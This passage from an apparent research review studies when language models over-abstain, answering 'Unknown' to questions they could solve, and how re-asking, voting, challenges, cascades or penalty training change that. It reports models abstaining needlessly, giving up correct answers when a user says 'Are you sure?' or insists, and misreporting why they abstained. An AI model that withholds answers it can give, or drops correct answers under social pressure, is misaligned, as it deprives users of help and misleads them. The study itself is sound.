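| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 | 55 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others with the formula for recovery accuracy from totals, which assumes that the remaining answers keep their accuracy.

The questions the models skipped were much harder for them than the ones they answered, so they were not abstaining at random. Over all six rows, the models were right on about 91 per cent of the questions they chose to answer, and would have been right on about 57 per cent of those they skipped. After correcting for guesses between two options, these figures become 82 and 15 per cent. The abstentions were therefore far more informative about difficulty than GPT-4o's were in the experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, where the uncorrected figures were 69 and 60 per cent.

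When Ling and colleagues sent a follow-up message after each abstention, 66.1 per cent of the answers were correct, or about 32 per cent after the correction. This result is more favourable to the view that the models were holding back. Four of the six combinations of model and dataset were clearly above chance. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano on FLD and Gemini on FOLIO, which was a borderline case with 63.6 per cent correct on only 77 questions.

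The best combination reached 83.4 per cent, but the totals imply no more than 60 per cent for any combination. Much of this gap probably comes from the second attempt and the hint that an answer exists. The message also kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context.

If the usual model of guessing is roughly right, the two estimates together imply that the models could work out the answers to between 15 and 32 per cent of the questions they skipped, or 5 to 11 per cent of all questions. The models therefore abstained too often, and these answers are worth recovering, but most of the forced answers were little better than guesses.

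### Whether the extra option is to blame

Ling and colleagues call the effect "Abstention Inflation" and argue that simply having an extra option can trigger it. They base this on small changes to the prompt. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Replacing it with unrelated words, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and by 6.2 at most. In more than 95 per cent of the replies that chose a random word, the model wrote it out as the final answer. One reply read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Putting the option first or second instead of last changed the rate by no more than 4.1 points.

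The random-word experiment shows that models don't need the third option to be labeled "Unknown", but it doesn't separate the effect of having a third option from the effect of what that option means. In the "Cerulean" prompt, the question was still whether the hypothesis was "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts", and the listed answers were True, False and Cerulean. A careful human reader would also conclude that Cerulean meant "undetermined". A better control would be to ask only whether the hypothesis was true or false, and then offer Cerulean as a third answer. None of the published prompts do this.

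The same wording complicates the comparison with multiple-choice questions. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of four-option questions: ARC (school science), MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and LogiQA (logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams). The models abstained on 0.2 to 7.4 per cent of them, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. But the researchers did not change the instruction for these questions, whereas in the True/False prompts they also added "undetermined" to the question itself.

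Difficulty cannot explain the contrast. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano scored 50.6 per cent on LogiQA and 61.9 per cent on FLD. With the option, it abstained on only 5.6 per cent of LogiQA questions but 69.4 per cent of FLD questions. So the same model was far too reluctant to answer FLD questions and, if anything, far too willing to answer LogiQA questions. Whatever the cause, Ling and colleagues are right that a model's abstention rate in one format is a poor guide to its rate in another.

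A likely reason is that "undetermined" is a substantive answer in a deduction problem, meaning that the facts prove neither the hypothesis nor its opposite. A model that fails to find a proof has some grounds for giving this answer, and it may not be able to tell whether it stopped searching too early or there was no proof to find. The abstention on Kendra looks like an example. An exam question with four options, however, implies that one of them is right, so the model can choose the most plausible without proving anything.

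This would also explain why the models attributed at least 94.6 per cent of their abstentions to the question. Ling and colleagues call this an "introspective gap" between what the models can do and what they report. But a model that has just classified a hypothesis as undetermined by the facts can hardly give any other reason for abstaining. Since every problem had an answer, the classification was a logical error, which is different from misjudging its own ability.

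The abstentions were fairly stable. On three further runs of the same prompt, the models abstained every time on 66.1 per cent of the questions they had first skipped. If all questions had been equally likely to be skipped on each run, the figure would have been 8.2 per cent. This rules out pure chance, but either a bias in the prompt or a real difference in difficulty would make a model skip the same questions repeatedly.

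Over-abstention also depends on a model's size and training. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open model family, before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention on answerable questions. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest sizes, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning barely raised abstention. The three commercial models in the main test are light, inexpensive versions, so their makers' larger models may over-abstain less.

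The exact numbers may also be unreliable, because the researchers used copies of the commercial models running on a partner company's machines and report that these performed very differently from the public versions. They are still investigating the difference.

### Models that learn to abstain from penalties

The commercial models' tendency to abstain came from their general training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) deliberately trained models to abstain, after finding that instructions had little effect. They had told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models almost never abstained. At the highest penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 10 per cent wrong would average −9.1 points per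 question, while one that always abstains would score zero. On MedQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models never abstained in about 70,000 replies. Some models abstained more as the penalty rose, but only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate on GPQA rose from 4.9 per cent with no stated penalty to 20.8 per cent at the highest. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

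Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the same scoring rule into training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with λ = 10, when it is more than 91 per cent likely. With λ = 0, it should always answer, because wrong answers carry no penalty.

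Mohamadi and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The versions had the same starting point and training problems but different penalties (λ). On 2,538 other problems, the λ = 0 version was right 88.5 per cent of the time and almost never abstained. Its answers can therefore stand in for forced answers on the problems that a more cautious version skipped. A problem counts as skipped if the more cautious version abstained in at least half of 16 attempts.

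| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Problems skipped | λ = 0 version correct on the skipped problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 154 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 67 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 200 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 321 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 91 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 878 | 75.2 |

The λ = 1 version mostly abstained appropriately, since its sibling could solve only a third of the skipped problems, compared with 88.5 per cent of all problems. The λ = 10 version skipped more than five times as many problems, and its sibling could solve three quarters of them.

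A stricter threshold should produce this rise, and the numbers fit surprisingly well. The comparison assumes that each version skips everything the milder ones skip, which can only be roughly true of models trained separately. Under that assumption, going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 adds 46 skipped problems, and the λ = 0 version was right on about 68 per cent of them, compared with a new threshold of 67 per cent. For the next two steps, the figures are about 77 and 87 per cent, compared with thresholds of 83 and 91 per cent. Each increase in the penalty therefore made the model give up mainly problems where its chance of success was near the new threshold or a little below it.

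A comparison model in the same study makes it possible to measure recovery accuracy on a model's own withheld answers rather than a sibling's. Mohamadi and colleagues trained this model to state its confidence with each answer, then discarded the answers whose confidence fell below a threshold. Because the discarded answers still exist, recovery accuracy can be calculated exactly from the totals. With a threshold of 50 per cent, 5.3 per cent of the answers were discarded, and about 26 per cent of those were correct. At 91 per cent, 54.7 per cent were discarded, and about 84 per cent of those were correct. The model, its answers and the problems were the same in both cases, so the difference in recovery accuracy comes only from where the tester set the threshold.

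All these withheld correct answers count as over-abstention by the definition used here, because the model could have answered correctly, but that classification is debatable. A user who really would lose ten points for each error should still not want the skipped problems answered. On the 878 problems that the λ = 10 version skipped, the λ = 0 version would earn 75.2 points per hundred problems for its correct answers and lose 246 for its wrong ones. The total is negative for every penalty the researchers tested, on both maths and medical questions.

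An average can still hide individual problems that the model had no good reason to skip. Mohamadi and colleagues found some in Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which. The λ = 0 version of a smaller Qwen model solved one seven-person puzzle in every attempt, while the λ = 10 version abstained in 71.9 per cent of its attempts. In one abstention, it followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 version almost to the solution, wrote that things were getting complicated, and stopped. In the 44 abstentions that the researchers classified, the model cited time or effort in 59 per cent and said the puzzle was too hard in 23 per cent. The reasons were much the same whether abstaining had avoided an error or prevented a likely success, so they are no better than the commercial models' self-diagnoses for deciding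 when to press the model for an answer.

The results on medical questions were less encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Without a penalty (λ = 0), it answered nearly everything and was right half the time. With λ = 1, it abstained on 46 per cent of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 49.9 to 21.9 per cent of the total. Forcing answers to the skipped questions would mostly have produced errors. The λ = 0 version got 37.6 per cent of them right, or about 17 per cent after correcting for guessing. On MedQA, which neither version had seen in training, it got 36.0 per cent of the skipped questions right, or about 15 per cent after the correction.

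### When the evidence is missing

The maths problems contained everything needed to solve them, but a model that answers from documents may lack the relevant fact, and forcing it to answer will not supply that fact. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, studied this situation with a system in which a searcher looks for passages in Wikipedia and a generator answers from them, or abstains if they seem insufficient. When the researchers forced the generator to answer in those cases, its accuracy fell substantially.

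Their other results suggest why. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the searcher found sufficient evidence for about 60 per cent of the questions, averaged over seven datasets. For the rest, the generator has to rely on memory or a lucky inference. An untrained Qwen3-8B without search answered only 18.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and facts that are hard to find in Wikipedia are probably hard to remember too. The answers are free-form, so blind guesses add almost nothing to accuracy.

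The scoring rule in this system can also cause over-abstention. In training, an abstention earns a point when no passage contains the answer, and a definite answer earns a point when it is correct. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the chance that the passages lack the answer. If a forced answer would be correct 40 per cent of the time, but there is a 45 per cent chance that the passages lack the answer, the generator scores higher on average by abstaining.

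Park and colleagues worried that the generator would learn to accept only clean, easy evidence. They therefore took passages that contained the answer, added three irrelevant ones, and trained on these mixtures as well, so that the generator had to answer despite the noise. Without these examples, it abstained more often when it should have answered. It also scored 2.6 points lower on average in the final test, where it could not abstain. This suggests that a model that abstains too readily during training gets less practice at answering from messy evidence, and that later prompting it without the option to abstain doesn't fully make up for this. The extra examples may also have helped by getting the generator used to irrelevant text, so over-abstention may not account for all of the 2.6 points.

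The opposite adjustment took about 100 further training steps. These rewarded only correct answers and raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. The generator had already been following the instruction to always answer, and there was little left to gain.

### Passing skipped problems to a less cautious model

One can pass the question to a model that abstains less often, instead of forcing an answer from the one that abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues call this cascading. Each maths problem goes to the λ = 10 version first, then to the λ = 5 version if the first abstains, and so on down to λ = 0. The process stops at the first definite answer, so the answer comes from the most reliable model that doesn't abstain.

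| Versions in the cascade | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Newly answered problems that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 only | 62.85 | 34.39 | 2.75 | – |
| Adding λ = 5 | 82.62 | 12.01 | 5.37 | 88 |
| Adding λ = 2 | 86.69 | 7.08 | 6.23 | 83 |
| Adding λ = 1 | 88.54 | 4.60 | 6.86 | 75 |
| Adding λ = 0 | 89.97 | 0.07 | 9.96 | 32 |

The last column is the rise in correct answers divided by the fall in abstentions. Most of the λ = 10 version's abstentions are well worth passing on to the λ = 5 version, which answers about two thirds of them and gets 88 per cent of those right. But in the last step, the λ = 0 version receives only the problems on which all four cautious versions abstained, and it gets more than twice as many of them wrong as right.

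The λ = 0 version alone was right on 88.48 per cent of the problems and wrong on 11.44 per cent. The cascade that stops at λ = 1 was right on practically the same share, 88.54 per cent, but wrong on only 6.86 per cent. It abstained on the other 4.60 per cent, and these abstentions replaced errors. This is a good argument against forcing an answer to every question, at least for a user who can use an abstention.

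The full cascade needed 1.58 queries per problem on average. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 version did slightly better, at 91.05 per cent correct, but needed ten times as many queries. The cascade therefore uses fewer queries and gives more control over errors, but someone must first train five versions of the model. All these figures also count some correct answers as errors, since 10 to 21 per cent of the answers marked wrong, depending on the version, differed from the reference solution only in notation.

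A simpler variant sends the skipped problem back to the same model with the same prompt, relying on randomness in its output to produce a different attempt. On Knights and Knaves, up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 version from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent correct and cut abstentions from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent, so about 79 per cent of the recovered answers were correct. Lucky guesses can explain very little of this, because puzzles with at least five islanders have at least 32 possible solutions. The model could still abstain on every attempt, so it answered mainly when it found a line of reasoning that seemed to work. Requiring an answer on the next attempt would have removed that filter.

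### Comparing the figures

Differences in raw recovery accuracy between question formats mostly reflect the number of answer options. The commercial models scored 66 per cent on the True/False logic problems they had skipped, but after correction for guessing, they could apparently work out only about 32 per cent. That is close to the λ = 0 version's 33.6 per cent on competition maths, where answers are free-form and need almost no correction. The score on medical questions was slightly higher than on maths, at 38 per cent, but falls to 17 per cent after correction.

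The model's threshold for abstaining matters at least as much, as the maths results show, so high recovery accuracy may reflect a model that abstains very readily rather than an effective push. Recovery accuracy is informative only alongside the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers the model gave without being pushed.

Missing evidence lowers the figure for a different reason, and training matters here too. A generator trained to check its passages will, if the training worked, abstain mainly when they lack the answer. The commercial models had all the necessary facts but wrongly treated them as insufficient. Pressure to answer can help those models finish the deduction, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the passages.

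These results don't settle whether a developer should offer the option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that giving medical models an explicit option to abstain led to safer behaviour. The MedQA results suggest that this effect depends heavily on the model and the test. The 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues prompted never used the option, so removing it would have changed nothing. But their λ = 1 medical model did use it, and on the exam questions it skipped, forcing its sibling model to answer would have produced about five wrong answers for every three right ones.

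## Asking again without knowing which replies were wrong

In their experiment with guided stimulation, Ling and colleagues re-asked only questions that they already knew the model had failed. An ordinary user doesn't know which replies are wrong and can only ask again about good and bad ones alike. The user might sample the same question several times and take the most common answer, rephrase the question, ask "Are you sure?", or insist on an answer. None of these gives the model evidence about the subject itself. Sampling adds no information, and rephrasing changes only the wording. A challenge shows that the user has doubts, and insistence shows that the user believes an answer exists, or believes a particular answer.

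Most of the experiments below start from wrong answers rather than abstentions. Wrong answers are probably harder to repair, because the model already prefers a wrong answer, whereas a model that abstains may rank the right answer first. The repair rates may therefore understate how many abstentions a user could recover. The losses of correct answers apply directly to anyone who challenges every reply.

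### Sampling the same question and voting

Answers to the same question differ because models choose their words partly at random. Voting over many samples removes this randomness and leaves the answer the model is most likely to give. A large vote will almost always be right if the right answer has a 40 per cent chance and no wrong answer has more than 20, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer has a 50 per cent chance.

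Voting works well on school maths, probably because mistakes in the working lead to many different wrong numbers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on GSM8K. The model answered 76.7 per cent of the problems correctly with one attempt, 82.5 per cent with a vote of three, and 88.2 per cent with a vote of nine. When three copies of the model criticised one another's answers instead, they scored only 83.0 per cent, although they also produced nine responses in all.

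Voting helps much less with obscure facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared several ways of choosing among them.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct, average of three models (%) |
|---|---|
| No sampling: the likeliest word at each step | 21.2 |
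| One sample at random | 13.3 |
| Most common sample | 22.0 |
| Sample ranked first by a classifier reading the model's internal state | 23.7 |
| Same classifier, with the right answer added if it was missing | 32.0 |
| Any correct sample counts | 44.3 |

A correct answer appeared at least once for 44.3 per cent of the questions, about twice as often as voting selected one. But even an unlikely answer will probably appear once if enough samples are drawn. If an answer has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer with a probability of half a per cent therefore has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in ten samples and a 99 per cent chance in a thousand. Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, and a user without the answer key can't tell which.

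For example, the researchers asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. "Volvo" appeared among the thousand samples, but too rarely to win a vote. When asked to judge each candidate, the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98 per cent probability of being true. The classifier, however, ranked both correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones.

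Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge, for a given way of scoring answers, as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The bus question has two correct and four wrong candidates, which make eight pairs. Scoring by the probability of producing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, scoring by the model's own judgement ranks five, and scoring by the classifier ranks all eight. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal state ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

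In about 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in a thousand attempts. Asking again is very unlikely to recover those answers. The researchers had to train the classifier on other questions with known answers, so it does not remove the need for labels. It raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over asking once.

When models can abstain, "Unknown" can also win the vote. The models that Ling and colleagues tested mostly abstained again when given the same True/False problem. A user could discard every "Unknown" and take the most common of the other replies, but this is close to removing "Unknown" as an option, and many of the remaining answers would be guesses. Repeated attempts worked much better on the Knights and Knaves puzzles of Mohamadi and colleagues. A model can check a proposed solution to these puzzles against the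 clues, but it has no similar check when asked who made a bus.

### Rephrasing and prompts that help recall

Rewording a question can help a model recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares what 13 models have stored with what they can recall, using facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had stored over 95 per cent of the facts. Their failures were mostly in recall, and were concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions. For instance, a model might name the author of a minor novel but fail to name the novel when given the author. A user may therefore gain more by reversing a question, or wording it as an encyclopedia would, than by using synonyms.

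A user who rephrases the question still has to choose between the answers. If one wording produces "Unknown" and another produces a name, the model could have recalled the name or guessed it. If two wordings produce different names, the user learns that the model is unreliable on this question but not which name is right.

A recall prompt is an instruction to write down related facts before answering. To find a song's record label, the model might first list the band, the album and the year. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) calls this "factual priming" and finds that the related facts help the model reach the answer. The model writes these facts itself, so it gets no outside information, but it then generates its answer from text that includes them. Producing extra text also helps by giving the model more computation before it answers.

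The main evidence is that reasoning before answering consistently raised pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts. The rise held even when k was large, so reasoning made some answers reachable that the model would otherwise almost never produce. But pass@k doesn't measure whether the model can pick out the correct answer. The recalled facts can also mislead, since answers were correct less often when the model had invented facts while reasoning. Favouring attempts that stated facts but invented none improved accuracy considerably. A user can sometimes do the same by hand, because the band and the album may be easier to check than the label.

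Training can go further than prompting. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for their own rare correct answers, which made many of those answers reliable. This supports the view that a wrong answer often reflects poor access to a stored fact. But the method needs known answers for training, and the model must already produce the right one occasionally. It probably couldn't recover the facts that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' thousand samples.

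### Asking again in the same conversation

When a user repeats a question in the same conversation, the model can see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of seeing that answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received a second message and made a final choice. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Some second messages contained advice that the researchers had invented and attributed to another model, and others contained no advice.

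Gemma never changed its answer when it received no advice and could see its first answer. The published averages imply that it changed its answer in about 12 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden, because of randomness and small differences in the prompt. Gemma was not merely copying the visible answer, because when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one on a trivial task, it rejected the replacement about three quarters of the time. The effect also disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore more likely to get one in a new conversation, although a different answer is not necessarily a better one.

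*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect on wrong answers. When a model saw its own earlier wrong solution and received no advice, it corrected 8.5 per cent of the errors. When the same text appeared as another participant's solution, it corrected 15.7 per cent. Adding a note that gave the correct answer without reasons raised these figures to 23.3 and 44.8 per cent, and adding a sound explanation raised them to 71.4 and 80.0 per cent. Seeing its own earlier solution also helped the model keep correct answers. A note recommending a wrong answer without reasons led to errors 27.6 per cent of the time when the model had no earlier turn, and 1.9 per cent when it could see its own correct solution.

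Starting a new conversation doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice in the same conversation. Asking again in that conversation, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. These errors were unusually persistent because the model had already repeated them once, but asking again also corrected almost no errors in Tran's wider set of questions.

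In the same study, a single retrieved sentence repaired 67 to 76 per cent of the persistent errors if it included the answer, and at most 12 per cent if it didn't. Given the option to abstain, the model corrected none of the 81 errors but abstained on 94 per cent of them. It also abstained on 62 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly both times, so avoiding errors this way would also lose most of those correct answers.

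### Asking "Are you sure?"

If users tended to ask "Are you sure?" after wrong answers, the question could be useful evidence of a mistake. A user who asks it after every reply gives the model no information about which replies are wrong, but the model may still treat the question as a sign that it made a mistake.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ten models, using seven classification tasks and five wordings of the challenge. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one. Accuracy still fell because the models had started with more correct answers than wrong ones, and because changing a wrong answer did not always correct it.

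This trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Let a be accuracy before the challenge, f the share of correct answers that the model then loses, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The challenge gains (1 − a)r and loses a·f, so it raises accuracy only if

a < r/(r + f)

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for small Qwen and Llama models under several kinds of pushback, including simple doubt and emotional appeals. The models lost 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their correct answers, respectively. They corrected wrong answers in 17 and 19 of 136 episodes. The table applies the rule to these results and to three of the 2023 models tested by Laban and colleagues.

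| Model and year of test | Correct answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Challenge helps only if accuracy was below (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 10.4 | at most 30.3 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023 | 54.9 | at most 79.7 | 59 |
| Claude V2, 2023 | 53.4 | at most 69.7 | 57 |
| Small Qwen model, 2026 | 41.8 | 12.5 | 23 |
| Small Llama model, 2026 | 43.1 | 14.0 | 24 |

The figures for 2023 are upper limits because they count every changed wrong answer as a repair. Even so, the challenge should have lowered accuracy for all three models, which started at 88, 71 and 75 per cent. Accuracy fell much further when the challenge included an opinion, even without a reason. "Are you sure?" alone lowered the ten models' accuracy by 8 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

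More recent results are mixed. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and maths questions with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models gave up correct answers while others strongly resisted, and their accuracy before the challenge did not fully explain the difference. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers after "Are you sure?", although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 42 per cent. In further tests in the same paper, telling the model that its earlier judgement was wrong caused such losses, while criticising its reasoning without making that claim caused none.

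The 2025 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues helps to explain why a model that keeps its answer when a question is simply repeated may change it when contradicted. An ideal reasoner choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so it should ignore an adviser who is right half the time. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice from such an adviser made it switch more often than not whenever its confidence was below 77 per cent. When the adviser was 70 per cent accurate, this threshold was 96 per cent, when it should have been 70. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

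Gemma still followed opposing advice 39 per cent of the time when its own answer was visible, compared with 85 per cent when it was hidden. The invented adviser recommended a specific answer and had a stated accuracy, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of asking "Are you sure?".

### Asking the model to check its own work

A more careful challenge is to ask the model to review its answer, describe any problems and then try again. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. On GSM8K, two rounds lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 75.9 to 74.7. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round and recovered only slightly after a second.

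Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct labels to decide when to stop, so a model was never asked to revise a right answer. Huang and colleagues reproduced this effect, and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose 14 points to 89.7 per cent. Much of that gain could come from eliminating wrong options. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong on 24.2 per cent of questions. If it had then guessed at random among the other four options without repeating itself, two guesses would have corrected half of those errors, adding 12 points.

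A model can also appear to correct itself because the second prompt is better than the first. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write text that included a list of required concepts, and the review prompt explained this task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent on its first attempt, and its score fell to 75.1 per cent after it reviewed its work.

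The 2023 results don't rule out useful checking. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) reports that a more specific verification prompt improved results without outside feedback. The problems were short, averaging about 52 words, and most answers were numbers or names, which are relatively easy to check. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

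Making models ignore all challenges would not be a good solution. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training models not to give up correct answers when the user offers no new information can make them worse at correcting wrong answers when the user supplies relevant evidence.

### Insisting on an answer

A user who says "just give me an answer" forces an answer while adding only the claim that one exists. A user who insists on a particular answer gives the model something to agree with. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied this second kind of pressure in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, testing four open models on difficult research questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory.

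The researchers then asked the questions again with supporting passages and reminded each model of its own wrong answer. In one version, the earlier answer appeared as a confident reply from the assistant. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. Neutral passages were on topic but lacked the correct answer, which the complete sets of passages contained. All changes in the table are relative to the same passages with no reminder.

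| Model | Abstention with neutral passages, after confident assistant (points) | Abstention with neutral passages, after insisting user (points) | Correct answers lost / gained with complete passages, after confident assistant | Correct answers lost / gained with complete passages, after insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −31.9 | −1.5 | 7 / 1 | 14 / 1 |
| gpt-oss | −6.7 | +41.3 | 17 / 7 | 67 / 5 |
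| Qwen3.5 | −6.7 | +21.1 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 9 |
| Nemotron | −0.2 | −0.4 | 102 / 18 | 179 / 7 |

With neutral passages, the confident assistant reply reduced Gemma's abstentions, but all 191 of its new definite answers were wrong. Without the reply, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of them, repeated the wrong answer on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31 and failed to complete two. The questions and passages made a correct answer very unlikely, so this is not a fair estimate of recovery in general. It does show that when a model abstains less, all of its new answers can be wrong.

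Insistence from the user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, which abstained far more often. Pagadala and colleagues warn that the speaker and the wording changed together, so this result does not establish that models trust their own earlier answers and resist users. Only the user's version asked the model to confirm the answer, and a reply that it could not confirm it counted as an abstention. In separate tests with search tools and identical wording, Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong answer more often when the user suggested it, Nemotron adopted it more often when it appeared as the assistant's own, and the average difference was zero.

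A user's insistence also caused gpt-oss to change correct answers to "Unknown" when the passages contained the answer. Of the 67 correct answers it lost, 34 became abstentions, 19 became the user's wrong answer, 12 became other wrong answers, and two became replies with no single answer.

Asking the model to verify before answering produced a similar trade-off in a smaller test. Nemotron gave 72 replies under each instruction, half with decisive evidence and half without. Telling the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence reduced wrong answers from 39 to 25. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 31 to 29, while abstentions rose from 2 to 13 and unscorable replies from 0 to 5.

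## Chain-of-thought prompting and longer reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually with an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their makers trained them to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. With many of these models, the user can turn the reasoning off or set a reasoning budget, which limits its length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

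### Finding an answer or settling on one

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and everything it has written becomes part of what it reads next. Written steps can therefore store intermediate results. In the problem about Kendra, the model must derive that the greenbottle is a thirstiness before it can take the last step, and once it has written down that result, it can use it like a given fact. Steps can also bring up related facts that help the model recall the one it needs, or let it check a candidate answer against the conditions, as in the Knights and Knaves puzzles. In each case, the model has better grounds for an answer than it had at the start.

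Reasoning can also lead a model to commit to an answer without giving it better grounds for that answer. A model that writes for long enough will usually mention some candidate, which then becomes part of its input. Later steps may repeat the candidate or add made-up details that support it, until the model is confident enough to answer rather than abstain. Training that does not penalise wrong answers can encourage this.

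Reasoning should help most when the answer follows from the given facts in several steps, or when the model has stored the fact but cannot easily recall it. It cannot help a model answer when a premise is missing or nobody knows the fact.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped little in an early test on abstentions, the original WakenLLM study by Ling, Tang and colleagues, which used it as a baseline. It raised GPT-4o's score on FLD from 51.0 to 54.1 per cent and changed little elsewhere. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. The instruction helps even less in models that already reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that "think step-by-step" raised the score of the small model gpt-oss-20b by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia and search questions, and that the models it tested gained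 nothing on competition maths. Most recent work therefore switches reasoning on and off or changes its length.

### Recalling single facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that reasoning step by step helps a great deal with recalling facts the model has stored, even when there is nothing to work out, as with the question of where the band Oasis played their first gig. To test storage, the researchers gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and the model had to get all four right more often than not. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the 2,150 facts without reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it.

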